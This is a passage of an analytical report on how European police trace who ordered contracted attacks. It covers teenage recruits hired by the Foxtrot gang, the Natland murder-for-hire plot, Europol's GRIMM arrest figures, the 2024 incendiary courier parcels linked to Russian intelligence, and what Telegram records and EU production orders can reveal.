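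The person Europol calls an "instigator" may be the client or somebody working for the client. If a government paid a gang leader to have a person shot, the gang leader would probably count as an instigator, even though the government was the client. Arresting an instigator therefore doesn't always show who wanted the attack.

Cornelia Riehle (2025) writes in *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* that criminal networks lower their risk and shield themselves from the police by hiring teenagers they don't know. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, Foxtrot often has no direct link to the very young people who do its work. Swedish law also gives gangs a reason to hire children. Blackburn (2026) reports in *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests* that Sweden could not prosecute children under 15 and left them to social services. Because these children face no sentence, they can't be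 offered a shorter one in return for cooperating.

Foxtrot dates from 2021 and also smuggles drugs. Rawa Majid leads the gang, which has used children as young as 13, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Teen hitman from Norway hired by Iran-backed gang that ‘targets Jews’* (2026). British prosecutors say it pays young people to commit violence for clients that include the Iranian state, according to Reuters' *Norwegian teen jailed for 20 years for UK murder plot* (2026). Britain and the United States have imposed sanctions on the gang, and Britain cited attacks on Jewish and Israeli targets in Europe for the Iranian regime. However, governments can impose sanctions without a court first testing the evidence. Sanctions are also little evidence of who ordered any particular attack, since a broker can have many clients.

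### Young Swedes hired for attacks in Denmark

From April 2024, criminals repeatedly hired young Swedes for attacks in Denmark. By August, the Danish justice minister, Peter Hummelgaard, had counted at least 25 instances, according to *Swedish boys hired for murders in Denmark*, a summary by the Danish news agency Ritzau of three cases about to reach the courts in Copenhagen.

The most detailed of the three concerns a 15-year-old charged with attempted murder. Prosecutors alleged that a 59-year-old man supplied him with pistols to shoot members of the Comanches gang in Brøndby, near Copenhagen. The attempt failed, possibly because the intended victims weren't there.

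If the charge is right, the boy knew which gang he was supposed to attack. Police could then start with that gang's enemies, though this would not tell them which one was the client. The 59-year-old alleged to have supplied the guns is an even better lead, because a supplier has to get guns to the recruit somehow, and investigators knew enough about him to give his age.

A 16-year-old who came to Denmark later to collect a gun, and who was also charged with attempted murder, apparently provided less information. It was unclear whom he was meant to kill. The special prosecutor, Andreas Emil Christensen, gave the police much of the credit for stopping the two shootings. The third defendant, aged 19, was expected to confess to setting off a hand grenade near a jeweller's shop in Valby one night in June. The explosion caused a lot of damage but hurt nobody.

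### The plot against Arvin Khoshnood

On 2 September 2025 a 16-year-old with a knife rang the doorbell of Arvin Khoshnood, a dissident Iranian researcher, in Malmö, Sweden. Khoshnood's wife answered, and the boy asked whether her husband was home. Khoshnood stayed out of sight and called the police. Euronews' *Five teens to go on trial in Sweden over attempted murder* reports this account from the charge sheet.

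Five teenagers went on trial in 2026, three for attempted murder and two for complicity. Prosecutors say the boy's co-defendants recruited him through encrypted messaging apps and promised to pay him if he killed Khoshnood. Three of the accused and another person allegedly gave him instructions, provided the knife and negotiated the terms. Prosecutors believed this other person was the mastermind but had not identified them.

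Investigators had therefore found several people around the boy without identifying the one they thought was in charge. Some of the co-defendants had allegedly worked with the mastermind and should have known more than the boy, but they may have known only another handle or been afraid to give a name.

In the statement Euronews quotes, the prosecutor, Per-Erik Rinsell, described young people taking on assignments from "individuals connected to organised crime". Such individuals could be working for a government, and the choice of victim might suggest Iran, but Rinsell did not allege Iranian involvement in that statement. Sweden's security service did allege it in the Stockholm embassy case.

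### Johannes Natland and "Agent 47"

Johannes Natland, from Stavanger, Norway, flew to Manchester on 17 March 2025, ten days after his eighteenth birthday. He had agreed to shoot someone for €25,000 without knowing who the target was. Police arrested him in a hotel in Huddersfield two days later. In July 2026 a jury at the Central Criminal Court convicted him of conspiracy to murder at a retrial, after more than 17 hours of deliberation, according to the Associated Press's *Norwegian teenager convicted for his role in murder-for-hire* (2026). In October Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb, who had also sentenced the Leyton arsonists, gave him 20 years.

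Accounts of how Natland was recruited differ. Pylas (2026), in *Norwegian teen sentenced to 20 years in prison for plotting murder*, writes that Foxtrot recruited him while he was playing a game online. According to a Sky News report republished by Vibe 107.6 as *Norwegian teenager found guilty of flying to UK*, the court heard that a boy he had met in a care home put him in touch with a member of the gang. That person passed him on to a recruiter called "Generalen" ("the General"), a 17-year-old from Natland's city. Both accounts may be true if they describe different steps in his recruitment.

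Generalen found Natland, but an English-speaking contact called "Agent 47" ran the job. The name apparently comes from the assassin in the *Hitman* video games. Agent 47 described the assignment as "Great Britain. As easy as can be." Counter Terrorism Policing's *Norwegian man convicted of conspiracy to commit murder in UK* (2026) says that Agent 47 told Natland which flight to take and what to do when he landed.

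Border Force officers stopped Natland at Manchester Airport and bailed him to return for the next direct flight home, according to The Jewish Chronicle. He took a taxi to Huddersfield instead. Agent 47 sent him to an address where he picked up cash, then gave him the name of a hotel. Natland also received maps, pictures and videos showing where to find a bag of guns in a wood. The bag held a pistol, a revolver and ammunition, which prosecutors put at 12 rounds and police at 19. Somebody had also provided a stolen Nissan with false plates.

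Natland was far less discreet than his handler. He told his girlfriend he was going on a "crazy mission" and sent her a selfie with a gun. When a friend in Norway asked if he had tested the weapons, he wrote, "They will be tested on the guy." His defence was that he had planned to shoot himself in the foot to get out of the job, but these messages helped to defeat it.

The official British accounts don't explain what led officers to his hotel room at 5.15am. Commander Helen Flanagan, the head of counter-terrorism policing in London, credited British and Norwegian officers, so the tip may have come from Norway. Several people there knew something, including the girlfriend, at least one friend and Generalen. Handlers can't easily stop a boastful teenager from telling his friends that he has been hired, even when they withhold the client's name from him.

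### A murder plot without a known victim

Natland's messages showed that he meant to kill a man, but police never identified the target. This makes the client much harder to find, because detectives investigating a planned murder would normally ask who wanted the victim dead. At Leyton, the target helped connect the arson to Wagner because the warehouse sent aid to Ukraine.

He might have learned more if police had arrested him later. The last message he received before the arrest read "We have much to do tomorrow", and police say he was due to carry out the killing within hours. Agent 47 would presumably have had to send him a name, a photograph or an address before then. But officers could hardly leave an armed man at large to find out who his intended victim was. Handlers therefore benefit from revealing the target at the last moment, because police have good reason to step in before the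 recruit learns anything useful.

The client is also unknown. Prosecutors argued that Natland was working for Foxtrot, and one of his friends remembered him talking about the "Swedish Foxes". Flanagan said he was "clearly being tasked by someone in the Foxtrot Network", but that police had found no evidence of a direct link to Iran in this case. Headlines about an "Iran-backed gang" therefore reflect the reputation of Foxtrot, the broker. The client could just as well have been a drug dealer with a grudge.

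Police had more success with the people who had helped. A Norwegian court convicted Generalen in 2025 of attempting to "contribute to murder" and sentenced him to 14 years. According to the Sky News report, his conviction also concerned two murders in Sweden, which may help explain why a 17-year-old received such a long sentence. In July 2026 a 16-year-old in Norway was awaiting trial over his part in the plot. By October Norwegian police had charged three more people, possibly including the 16-year-old, and prosecutors had yet to decide whether to indict them.

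British police arrested a 27-year-old man in September 2025 on suspicion of conspiracy to murder and released him under investigation. In May 2026 they arrested two men in Bradford on suspicion of handling a stolen car, presumably the Nissan, and later bailed them. None of the three had been charged when the police described the arrests, so any part they played in the plot remains unproven.

Agent 47's identity and whereabouts were still unknown when the judge sentenced Natland, 19 months after his arrest, even though Generalen had been caught. Generalen must have had some way of putting Natland in touch with Agent 47, but it may have been only a username. In a brokered job, the recruiter and the handler can be different people, and one may be convicted without police learning the other's name.

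### How far up arrests reach

In April 2025 Europol set up a task force called GRIMM, led by Sweden, to investigate these networks. It now brings together police from 11 countries, including Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom. Europol's *Operational Taskforce GRIMM* reports 193 arrests in the first six months. The breakdown in TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* is as follows:

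| Role | What the person is suspected of | Arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Instigator | Ordering the attack and paying for it | 6 |
| Recruiter | Finding someone to carry it out | 84 |
| Enabler | Arranging weapons, transport or payment | 40 |
| Perpetrator | Carrying out the attack, or preparing to | 63 |

Two-thirds of those arrested were not accused of committing the violence themselves. Police caught more recruiters than perpetrators, but instigators made up only 3 percent of the arrests. In the Russian cases, by contrast, European police rarely catch anyone who ranks above the people doing the work.

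Arresting six instigators and 63 recruits may be a better result than it looks, because each instigator may use many recruits. If each instigator ordered ten attacks and used a new recruit every time, a police force that was equally good at catching both would arrest about six instigators along with 63 recruits. If each instigator ordered only one attack, the same figures would mean that recruits were about ten times as likely to be caught. The totals don't show which case is closer to the truth.

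The figures also don't show how police found the 84 recruiters. A detective might identify a recruiter from a captured teenager's phone or by reading the group chat where the recruiter posted the job, so the count is not proof that arrested recruits led police to the recruiters.

The task force made 280 arrests in its first year, including six "High Value Targets", according to The Brussels Times' *EU Most Wanted list expands as Europol tackles ‘violence-as-a-service’* (2026). Of these, 87 came in the second six months, fewer than half as many as in the first. The drop may have occurred because early arrests came from investigations that were well advanced, or because police turned to suspects who were harder to catch. The six High Value Targets are not necessarily the six instigators, because Europol also applies the "High Value Target" label to recruiters.

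Investigators also identified over 1,400 people and more than 14,000 accounts linked to the trade. If the 280 people arrested are all among the 1,400, they make up about one in five. Blackburn gives two examples of work that crossed borders. Police arrested a Dutch man accused of driving the getaway car for two minors after explosions in Germany, and a minor in Sweden over a shooting outside a Dutch prison.

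### Finding the leaders abroad

Police in Spain, Morocco and France arrested five more suspected organisers and recruiters in August and September 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Ordering Violence from Abroad* (2026) describes the arrests:

- In Sitges, Spain, a 21-year-old Swede suspected of involvement in around 20 serious violent offences. He allegedly trained young recruits to kill and supplied their guns and explosives.
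- In Tangier, Morocco, a 28-year-old Dane wanted for allegedly instigating murders and kidnappings.
- Also in Tangier, a 21-year-old Swede suspected of a leading role in Foxtrot and of instigating violent crimes in Sweden and Norway.
- In Agadir, Morocco, a 31-year-old Swede whom Swedish police call a central figure in directing a network's violence and drug trafficking.
- In Paris, a man in his mid-twenties suspected of recruiting people for attacks and instigating preparations for murder.

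Europol had classed at least four of the five as High Value Targets. There were six such arrests in the task force's entire first year. The alleged Foxtrot leader is probably Ali Namdar, also 21. *Alleged Foxtrot enforcer arrested in Morocco* (Tahir, 2026) reported Namdar's arrest that month. He was facing extradition on an accusation of attempted murder.

Sweden and Norway could seek the alleged Foxtrot leader because they already had his name. His profile went on the EU's public list of most wanted fugitives in April, and those of the men caught in Sitges and the 28-year-old Dane followed in May and June. Police arrested all three within about five months of publication. Europol says the list's website has played a central role in tracking down fugitives, but doesn't say that a tip from the public led to any of these three arrests.

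Gang leaders are probably easier to identify than intelligence officers. A 21-year-old who rose through a Swedish gang is likely to have former friends, rivals and perhaps a police record at home, and some who worked for him may know his face. Recruiters are easier still to identify when, like Generalen, they come from the same city as the recruit. Fewer people in the target country could recognise an officer in Moscow who has never been there.

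Gang leaders may also be easier to arrest once police have a name. Oleksandr Varyvoda, accused over the Vilnius fire, remains free in Russia, whereas Morocco arrested three men wanted in the Nordic countries in a single month. But ease of arrest depends more on where suspects are than on the kind of organisation they work for. A gang leader sheltered by a friendly government would be as hard to arrest as one of its own officers, and an intelligence service's contractor might be easier to arrest if he travelled to a country such as Spain.

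A captured broker could be the most informative person in the chain, because somebody had to place the order and agree a price with the gang, and the teenagers usually don't know who. But if the client was a government, it could have used its own intermediary, and the broker might know only that person. Brokers also have more to lose by talking than most recruits do, since a full account of one order could incriminate them in many others.

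## Getting past the handle by pooling arrests: the incendiary parcels of 2024

Investigators have identified the alleged middleman in the plot that put four incendiary parcels into European courier networks in July 2024, but do not have him in custody. None of the couriers is known to have understood the whole operation, and several could identify only a family friend or a Telegram account. Police and journalists learned more by comparing suspects and evidence from several countries.

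### Four parcels, three fires

On 19 July 2024 a Lithuanian citizen posted the four parcels in Vilnius, according to a prosecutors' statement on the website of VSD, Lithuania's State Security Department. Two were to go to Britain on DHL cargo planes and two to Poland in DPD lorries. They contained massage pillows, cosmetics and sex toys, and the pillows concealed incendiary devices with timers.

The first parcel caught fire at Leipzig airport early on 20 July, shortly before workers were due to load it onto a plane. A DHL employee later said that it would have caught fire on board if the plane had not been delayed, according to n-tv's *Verspätung verhinderte Feuer an Bord eines DHL-Frachtflugzeugs* (2026). The second burned in a lorry near Warsaw on 21 July, and the third in a DHL warehouse in Birmingham about a day later. No one was hurt. A fault stopped the fourth device from igniting,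 and Polish officers seized it intact, so investigators could compare it with devices from other cases.

### A month on the road

A group of newsrooms spent six months reconstructing how the parcels' contents had reached Vilnius. The results, published in *Revealed* (Weiss and Kopaleishvili, 2025) and by Flis and colleagues, draw on documents from Western intelligence services and interviews with officials, suspects' relatives and one of the suspects. No court has yet ruled on this version of events.

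On 24 June somebody sent a parcel from Narva, on Estonia's border with Russia, to a parcel locker in Riga. Vasilijs Kovacs, a 62-year-old living in rural Latvia, collected it as a favour to his son's godfather, Andrei Baburov, a retired Soviet naval officer in St Petersburg. On 27 June Kovacs and two nephews drove it to Vilnius. Nobody came for it, so he left it in the unlocked car for a while, and it was gone when he came back.

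Vyacheslav Chebanenko, a 33-year-old Ukrainian living in Warsaw, had taken the goods on the orders of a Telegram account called "Jarik Deppa". He carried them to a flat rented under a false name and divided them into four parcels. Aleksandras Šuranovas, a Lithuanian in his fifties, was supposed to fetch the parcels the next day and post them, but he got lost and never found the flat. "Jarik Deppa" told Chebanenko to pack everything up again. Chebanenko took it to Kaunas, in Lithuania, where another Ukrainian, Vladyslav Barkov, picked it up on 9 July.

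The journalists then lose track of the goods for a few days. On 12 July the goods were in the luggage hold of a tourist coach from Moldova to Riga. Baburov couldn't reach Kovacs, who had apparently been in a motorcycle accident, so he sent nostalgic photographs to an old shipmate in Riga, Aleksandr Katser, and asked for help. Katser's stepson went to the bus station. On 17 July Kovacs and his nephews drove to Vilnius again, and Barkov took the goods on to Kaunas and left them there in a parked Lexus.

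Vladyslav Derkavets, a 27-year-old Ukrainian, came from Katowice in southern Poland to collect them. He took orders from a different Telegram account, "Warrior". He assembled the four parcels in Vilnius, started the timers and gave them to Šuranovas, who posted the parcels under a false name. Reuters' *Sex toys and exploding cosmetics*, based on the account of an unnamed person with knowledge of the Polish investigation, reports that the handover took place in a park and that the man who came for the parcels used the code word "Mary".

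The goods therefore took 25 days to get from Narva to a courier's counter in Vilnius, 21 of them after Šuranovas lost his way. That mistake also brought in Barkov, Katser, Katser's stepson and Derkavets, none of whom appears in the journalists' account of the first attempt. When a job split among strangers goes wrong, the organisers may have to involve more people, and police can arrest any of them.

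### Who could have known what

Lithuanian prosecutors say the organisers gave separate tasks to different people, most of whom had no connection with each other. The tasks and orders in the table come from the journalists' reconstruction, except those in the first row, which come from trial testimony reported in The Baltic Times' *Vilnius court continues hearing in terrorism trial over incendiary device shipments* (2026). The last column is inferred from the tasks.

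| Person | Task | Who asked | What the person could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldaras Salmanovas and his partner, in Narva | Help with sending a parcel to Latvia | An acquaintance who visited from Russia | The acquaintance, and the name on the parcel |
| Kovacs and his nephews | Drive the goods from Riga to Vilnius, twice | Baburov | Baburov, and his story about the recipients |
| Katser and his stepson | Collect the goods from the coach | Baburov | Baburov, and the nephew who took the goods |
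| Chebanenko | Collect, divide and repack the goods | "Jarik Deppa" | The flat, and whatever he knew of "Jarik" |
| Barkov | Move the goods to and from Kaunas | "Jarik Deppa" | The cars and the hiding places |
| Derkavets | Start the timers and hand over the parcels | "Warrior" | What the parcels were, and what Šuranovas looked like |
| Šuranovas | Post the parcels | "Jarik Deppa" | The addresses, and what Derkavets looked like |

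Polish prosecutors similarly accuse "Vladyslav B.", presumably Barkov, of receiving packages and moving them between Vilnius and Kaunas, according to ThePrint.

### What each arrest gave by itself

Polish police arrested Derkavets in early August 2024. According to Reuters' source, he told investigators that a friend had introduced him to "Warrior" and that he and Warrior communicated only on Telegram. Weiss and Kopaleishvili write that Warrior had previously hired him to launder the proceeds of text-message fraud, for which a Polish court convicted him a year before the parcels. Despite this earlier work, he could apparently give the police only a username.

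Latvian officers arrested Kovacs in March 2025. He could name Baburov, but Baburov was in Russia. Baburov told reporters that his former submarine commander, Aleksandr Miroshnikov, had made the request through another old shipmate, Nikolai Zagorodny, supposedly to get a parcel to relatives. Miroshnikov died of cancer in early 2025. Zagorodny has had a stroke and reportedly can't speak, though his wife supports Baburov's story.

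Flis and colleagues advise caution about that story. Baburov said that Miroshnikov had sent the parcel to Riga by bus, whereas their law enforcement sources say it first came through a parcel locker, and he didn't mention that it passed through Latvia twice. Lithuania also wants to arrest Baburov over the plot, which gives him a reason to blame Miroshnikov, who is dead and can't contradict him. If Baburov is telling the truth, only Miroshnikov could have said where the parcel came from.

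Bosnian police caught another suspect, the Russian Aleksandr Bezrukavyi, in a guesthouse near the Croatian border in November 2024. According to Detektor's *Prevoz do ilegalnog prelaska granice i tajne posjete* (2025), he had two iPhones, an unused SIM card and €1,300 in cash. He told prosecutors he had come to Bosnia to hide because it was cheap and easy. Dubravko Campara, the prosecutor who questioned him, said Bezrukavyi never admitted anything or offered to cooperate.

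Police detained Daniil Bardadim, the teenage IKEA arsonist, in May 2024, more than two months before Šuranovas allegedly posted the parcels. According to LRT (2025), Šuranovas was the Lithuanian who had supplied Bardadim with more incendiary devices. Police may not yet have known where the devices came from, or may have suspected Šuranovas without enough evidence to hold him.

### Joining the cases

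Polish prosecutors opened their investigation in August 2024 on information from the security agency ABW, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland charges five over plot to send explosive courier packages* (2026). Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work across borders, then set up a joint investigation team with Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland and the United Kingdom. Members of such a team can share evidence directly instead of formally requesting each item. Estonia, Latvia, the United States, Canada and Europol also helped.

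Sharing evidence lets investigators compare more suspects with one another. If Poland and Lithuania hold five suspects each and work separately, each country can compare 10 pairs, or 20 in total. If they pool their evidence, they can compare 45 pairs, 25 of which match a suspect held in Poland with one held in Lithuania. Any pair might have a username, a car or a type of device in common.

A match, such as the same username on two phones, shows only that two cases are connected. To learn more, police need one case to include something the other lacks, such as a witness who has met the handler.

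The investigators and journalists have described several matches:

- **The test parcels.** Comparing cases revealed that somebody had sent two harmless parcels to the United States and Canada, and helped investigators find two more in Amsterdam, according to the prosecutors' statement on VSD's website. Polish prosecutors accuse Bezrukavyi of arranging for parcels of trainers and clothes to go from Warsaw to Washington and Ottawa, to learn how couriers handled them.
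- **The IKEA fire.** The same statement links several coordinators of the parcel plot to the fire in Vilnius, without naming them. The journalists' intelligence sources say that "Jarik Deppa" was involved in both, and also in the Marywilska fire in Warsaw.
- **A shop fire in Łódź.** Local media had put a fire at a Leroy Merlin store in July 2024 down to badly stored pesticides. Poland's National Prosecutor's Office confirmed to the journalists that it was sabotage, and other sources told them that Derkavets took part.
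- **"Warrior".** The account's operators also directed Sergei Yevseyev, according to Weiss and Kopaleishvili. Polish prosecutors have charged Yevseyev, a Ukrainian, over the theft of 14 cars and over his part in the parcel plot, for which he allegedly helped to obtain vehicles.

Weiss and Kopaleishvili conclude that the GRU used one criminal network and kept giving the same people new jobs until police caught them. Reusing people produces repeated names and accounts that investigators can match. The Łódź fire would probably still count as an accident if nobody had connected it to people already under suspicion.

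Eurojust's *Joint investigation team disrupts group using self-igniting parcels for terrorist attacks* (2026) credits the cooperation with exposing the operation and identifying 22 suspects. Ten of them are on trial, five in Poland and five in Lithuania. Blackburn's *Trial of five men accused of sending exploding parcels for Russia* (2026) reports international arrest warrants for another five. If those five are among the 22, seven suspects remain. They may include people like Katser, whom Latvian police arrested and then released.

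Eurojust has an interest in praising cooperation that it organised and paid for. Investigators also had sources other than pooled evidence. According to Reuters, the Polish case relies on testimony from at least five suspected members of the group and on secret findings by the security services. Outsiders can't tell how many of the links came from comparing phones and how many came from intercepted calls or informants.

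### From "Jarik Deppa" to Yaroslav Mikhailov

In September 2025 the journalists named the person behind "Jarik Deppa" as Yaroslav Mikhailov, a 37-year-old Russian from the Rostov region. "Jarik" is short for Yaroslav, so the username contained his real first name. The journalists had sent questions to the Lithuanian authorities, who responded by publicly naming three suspects just before the article came out. Mikhailov was probably one of the three, because the journalists credit their photograph of him to the prosecutors' website.

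Polish prosecutors also accuse a Russian called "Jaroslav M." of taking part, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Poland charges 4 Ukrainians, 1 Russian in alleged Russia-backed sabotage plot*. They left him out of the indictment because they didn't know where he was, but they have asked Azerbaijan, where the journalists believe he is hiding, to extradite him. These identifications may not be independent, since the journalists had documents from Western intelligence services that the prosecutors may also have received.

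Nobody has published the evidence that ties the account to the man. The most informative public material comes from Chebanenko, who is on trial in Warsaw. In July 2026 the judge read out his earlier statements, which Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian bomb plot defendant says he was acting on Russian handler's orders* (2026) reports in detail. Chebanenko said he had worked for Mikhailov for money. He feared that the pillows contained drugs, but "Yaroslav" promised they did not and said he wouldn't set Chebanenko up "because we were friends".

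If that was a real friendship and not just a friendly tone in a chat, Chebanenko could have given police much more than a username. Re:Baltica's *Russian Saboteurs Sent Exploding DHL Packages in Europe via Riga* (2025) reports that Mikhailov travelled around Europe on at least two forged Ukrainian passports. Other people he came near might therefore have recognised him too, and a coordinator who crosses borders can leave the same kinds of traces as the undercover officers of earlier decades. According to Flis and colleagues, Mikhailov got away when Polish authorities detained his associates.

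But Chebanenko is a difficult witness. He first told investigators that the trip to Lithuania was his own idea. In court he said that officers had driven him to interrogations with a bag over his head and that he had often agreed with whatever the investigator suggested. If so, Mikhailov's name could have come from the investigator too. However, Chebanenko made this complaint to withdraw his statements about his friend Bezrukavyi, and he still maintains that Mikhailov gave him his orders.

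Mikhailov's past may explain how he came to do this work. Flis and colleagues write that Russia's FSB had wanted him since at least 2015 for smuggling weapons, explosives or radioactive materials, but stopped looking for him in 2022. They think Russian intelligence probably recruited him then, in return for solving his legal problems. A court sentenced him in 2024, yet he seems to have avoided prison. In March 2025 he was back on Russia's wanted list, possibly so that Moscow could demand his return if a Western country caught him.

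Russia did something similar for Bezrukavyi, issuing a warrant for him for possessing drugs and weapons almost a month after Bosnian police arrested him at Poland's request. A Russian diplomat visited him in custody several times and attended one of his hearings, according to Detektor. The visits could be ordinary consular work, but the late warrant is harder to explain innocently. Campara thought it was meant to stop the extradition to Poland. Bosnia sent Bezrukavyi to Poland in February 2025, and Poland later rejected a Russian request for him as well.

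### "Warrior" and the GRU

The journalists describe Mikhailov as a middle manager on contract to the GRU who took orders from "Warrior" and did not choose the targets. Their sources in European intelligence services say whoever runs that account works at GRU headquarters in Moscow, in the Department of Special Tasks, which the GRU created in 2023 to carry out sabotage in the West. The Wall Street Journal also attributed the account to this unit.

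Two other news organisations, the Dossier Center and *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, have reported that Denis Smolyaninov and Vladimir Lipchenko, both officers in the department, were involved in the parcel plot. That doesn't mean either of them wrote the messages to Derkavets. Weiss and Kopaleishvili call "Warrior" "almost certainly" Mikhailov's control officer but don't name the officer.

There is much less public evidence about "Warrior" than about Mikhailov. Nobody has released messages, login records or intercepts that connect "Warrior" to a building in Moscow, and no defendant is known to have met "Warrior". Mikhailov is still free, so the claim that he took orders from "Warrior" probably doesn't come from a phone seized from him. Prosecutors are also more cautious in public than the journalists' sources. Neither Lithuanian prosecutors nor Eurojust names an officer. The prosecutors speak of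 organisers "having links with" Russian military intelligence, and Eurojust says only that investigators suspect the defendants worked on the GRU's behalf.

If the attribution is right, Derkavets was in direct contact with GRU headquarters, while Chebanenko's contact went through Mikhailov. That would be an exception to the rule of at least two layers of cut-outs that a European official described to the Financial Times. Despite this apparently direct contact, investigators have published neither a name nor a photograph of the person who wrote to Derkavets. They have both for Mikhailov, who travelled in Europe and made friends there.

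The Kremlin denies any part in the plot. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told Reuters, "We know nothing about it", and suggested the story might be fake news or "blind Russophobia". The GRU did not answer questions from Reuters.

### The trials

The Vilnius trial opened on 17 April 2026. The defendants are Šuranovas, Kovacs, one of Kovacs's nephews, Salmanovas and Daniilas Jencius, who has Russian and Lithuanian citizenship. The public reports do not describe Jencius's alleged part. Prosecutors accuse the five of organising and planning terrorist acts as members of an organised group, which can carry a life sentence. All five deny the charges. The prosecutor, Šarūnas Astrauskas, told the court that the authorities were still looking for other members of the group.

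Kovacs testified on 8 May that he had collected the parcel as an unpaid favour, did not know what was in it and knew only one of the other defendants. He said he had left it at an agreed place in Vilnius and that it then disappeared. Asked why his phone held a copy of Baburov's passport, he said it was there for technical or administrative reasons, according to The Baltic Times.

Parts of this are plausible. Zagorodny's wife said that friends often passed parcels between Russia and Europe, and Kovacs had a personal reason to oblige his son's godfather. The second journey is harder to explain. The recipients had apparently collected their parcel in June, but three weeks later he was driving another one to the same city for the same absent people. A relative told reporters that he was suspicious by then and refused at first, though he may have suspected only ordinary smuggling. Police also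 found a pistol under his kitchen sink with its serial number filed off. He says he doesn't know where it came from, and it has no known connection with the parcels.

Salmanovas's partner, Jelena Guseva, told the court that an acquaintance from Russia had asked him to send a parcel from Narva to Latvia. She thought the acquaintance had probably sent it himself, while she only paid the postage. In September 2025 the journalists still described the sender as unknown. If police can identify the acquaintance, they may be able to trace the parcel back into Russia without relying on Baburov's story about his dead commander.

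In Warsaw, Chebanenko says in his defence that he didn't know the pillows were dangerous and that he refused when Mikhailov told him to activate them all. According to the journalists' reconstruction, he activated them and then switched them off again after Šuranovas failed to arrive. Derkavets has denied the charges but given investigators "extensive explanations", which prosecutors won't disclose. Bezrukavyi told the Bosnian court that the case against him was political. Keshmer's *Si përfundoi një rus i arrestuar në Bosnje në një nga hetimet* reports that he began to speak in court about his role in August 2026, a year and a half after his extradition.

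In September the Vilnius court watched footage of a forklift carrying a burning parcel out of a warehouse and of a man packing a parcel, according to Daily Baltic's *Court begins reviewing recordings in DHL incendiary parcel case* (2026). On 7 October it heard an audio recording in which someone urged that chats be deleted, as Diena.lt's *DHL padegamųjų siuntų byla* reports. Neither trial is known to have produced a verdict by early December 2026.

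A verdict may settle little about who directed an operation. In August 2026 a court in Stuttgart ruled on three Ukrainians who had helped send two parcels with GPS trackers from Germany to Ukraine in a separate scouting operation. The Jerusalem Post's *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russian parcel bomb plot* reports that the court convicted one man, who had acted for an acquaintance from Russian-occupied Mariupol, and acquitted the other two for lack of evidence that they had knowingly taken part. The court found that a Russian state entity had initiated the operation but did not name the entity.

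## What platforms and payment records can add

Vladyslav Derkavets could apparently give Polish police only a username for "Warrior", but Telegram should have had at least a phone number. Payments also leave records at a bank, at an exchange or on a public ledger. Police can seek these records without the recruit's help, and the records sometimes lead to people the recruit has never met.

### What a messaging company holds

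Besides an account's phone number, Telegram stores a display name that it does not verify, according to its *Apple Privacy Labels Explained*. If users choose to sync their address book, Telegram also stores their contacts' names and numbers. A handler who synced the address book on a personal phone would have given the company a list of friends and colleagues.

ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, quotes a clause saying that Telegram may also collect IP addresses (which identify an internet connection), the devices someone has used and their past usernames. Telegram keeps this information for 12 months at most, so it can be gone before a slow investigation requests it.

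Whether Telegram has the messages depends on the type of chat. It stores ordinary "cloud chats" encrypted on its own servers and keeps the keys in several countries. In an end-to-end encrypted chat, only the users' devices have the keys, so the company can't read the messages even if a court orders it to. Telegram calls its version "secret chats" and, according to its policy as quoted by ConductAtlas, neither stores them nor logs their messages. Signal encrypts all its chats end to end.

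An encrypted chat may still be readable on the recruit's phone. Cloud chats can disappear from Telegram's servers, because the company removes an account's messages, media and contacts when the user deletes the account, according to the Mozilla Foundation.

### What Telegram gives the police

Until September 2024, Telegram's policy said that it might disclose a user's IP address and phone number if a court order confirmed that the user was a terror suspect. A month after French police arrested its chief executive, Pavel Durov, the company extended the policy to suspects in any criminal case that involves a breach of Telegram's terms, according to *Telegram expands cooperation with authorities beyond the scope of terrorism* (Schneider, 2024). After receiving such an order, Telegram does its own legal analysis and "may disclose" the same two items.

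ConductAtlas' *Law Enforcement Disclosure* records the same wording in May 2026. *Privacy Policy* (2026), a comparison of later versions, lists only advertising changes and a corrected date in the August 2026 revision. Under the advertising changes, Telegram estimates a user's country and city from the phone number or IP address. Police who get both could similarly estimate a handler's location, if neither is misleading.

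The policy change came five months after British police seized Dylan Earl's phone. It is not publicly known whether the police asked Telegram about Privet Bot, before or after the change.

A reply from Telegram can be very short. Cox (2026) published one in *Here's What Telegram Giving Data to the U.S. Government Looks Like*, from the American case against a man accused of taking part in the October 2023 attack on Israel. It contained a user ID, a phone number, a name and one IP address with a time. Investigators had obtained a court order, but Telegram wrote that it was providing the data "voluntarily" and did not accept that it was subject to US jurisdiction. VPNLab's *What Telegram hands US investigators, per a court letter* (2026) adds that the IP address came from the account's last login, 11 months before the date of the letter.

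Telegram releases its disclosure figures through a bot that shows users only the numbers for their own country. According to SecurityWeek, volunteers collect these figures. 404 Media's *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users* gives the newest known worldwide total, which covers January to March 2025. In those months, Telegram answered more than 5,000 requests and gave authorities data on 22,777 users, nearly four times the 5,826 of a year earlier.

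The earlier figure shows that Telegram already disclosed data before it changed its policy, though unevenly. 404 Media's *Telegram Confirms it Gave U.S. User Data to the Cops* reports that Telegram fulfilled only 14 US requests, concerning 108 users, in the first nine months of 2024. In the first three months of 2025, Telegram gave US authorities data on 1,664 users. These figures count only fulfilled requests, so they can't show how often Telegram refuses.

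A phone number or IP address is useful only if another company can connect it to a person. If someone bought the number without showing identification, the phone company has no name to give. An IP address leads to an internet provider, which may know which customer was using it at the time. On mobile networks, many customers often share one address, and the provider may also need the port number to tell them apart. Telegram's published reply did not include a port number. If the handler used a virtual private network (VPN), the address leads to the VPN company instead.

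If the address belongs to a Russian provider, European police are unlikely to get the customer's name. The address would still give them some evidence of the country the handler was in, which the recruit may not know.

### Orders across borders

EU police used to depend mainly on the authorities of the country where a company was based to get its data. Under Regulation 2023/1543, which applies from 18 August 2026, a prosecutor or judge in one member state can send a European Production Order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. A separate preservation order can make it keep data for 60 days while the authorities prepare a request.

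A prosecutor can order a company to hand over a phone number, or an IP address needed only to identify a user, for any criminal offence. An order for messages needs a judge's approval, and the offence must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The regulation covers companies outside the EU that offer services there, but it does not require them to decrypt anything.

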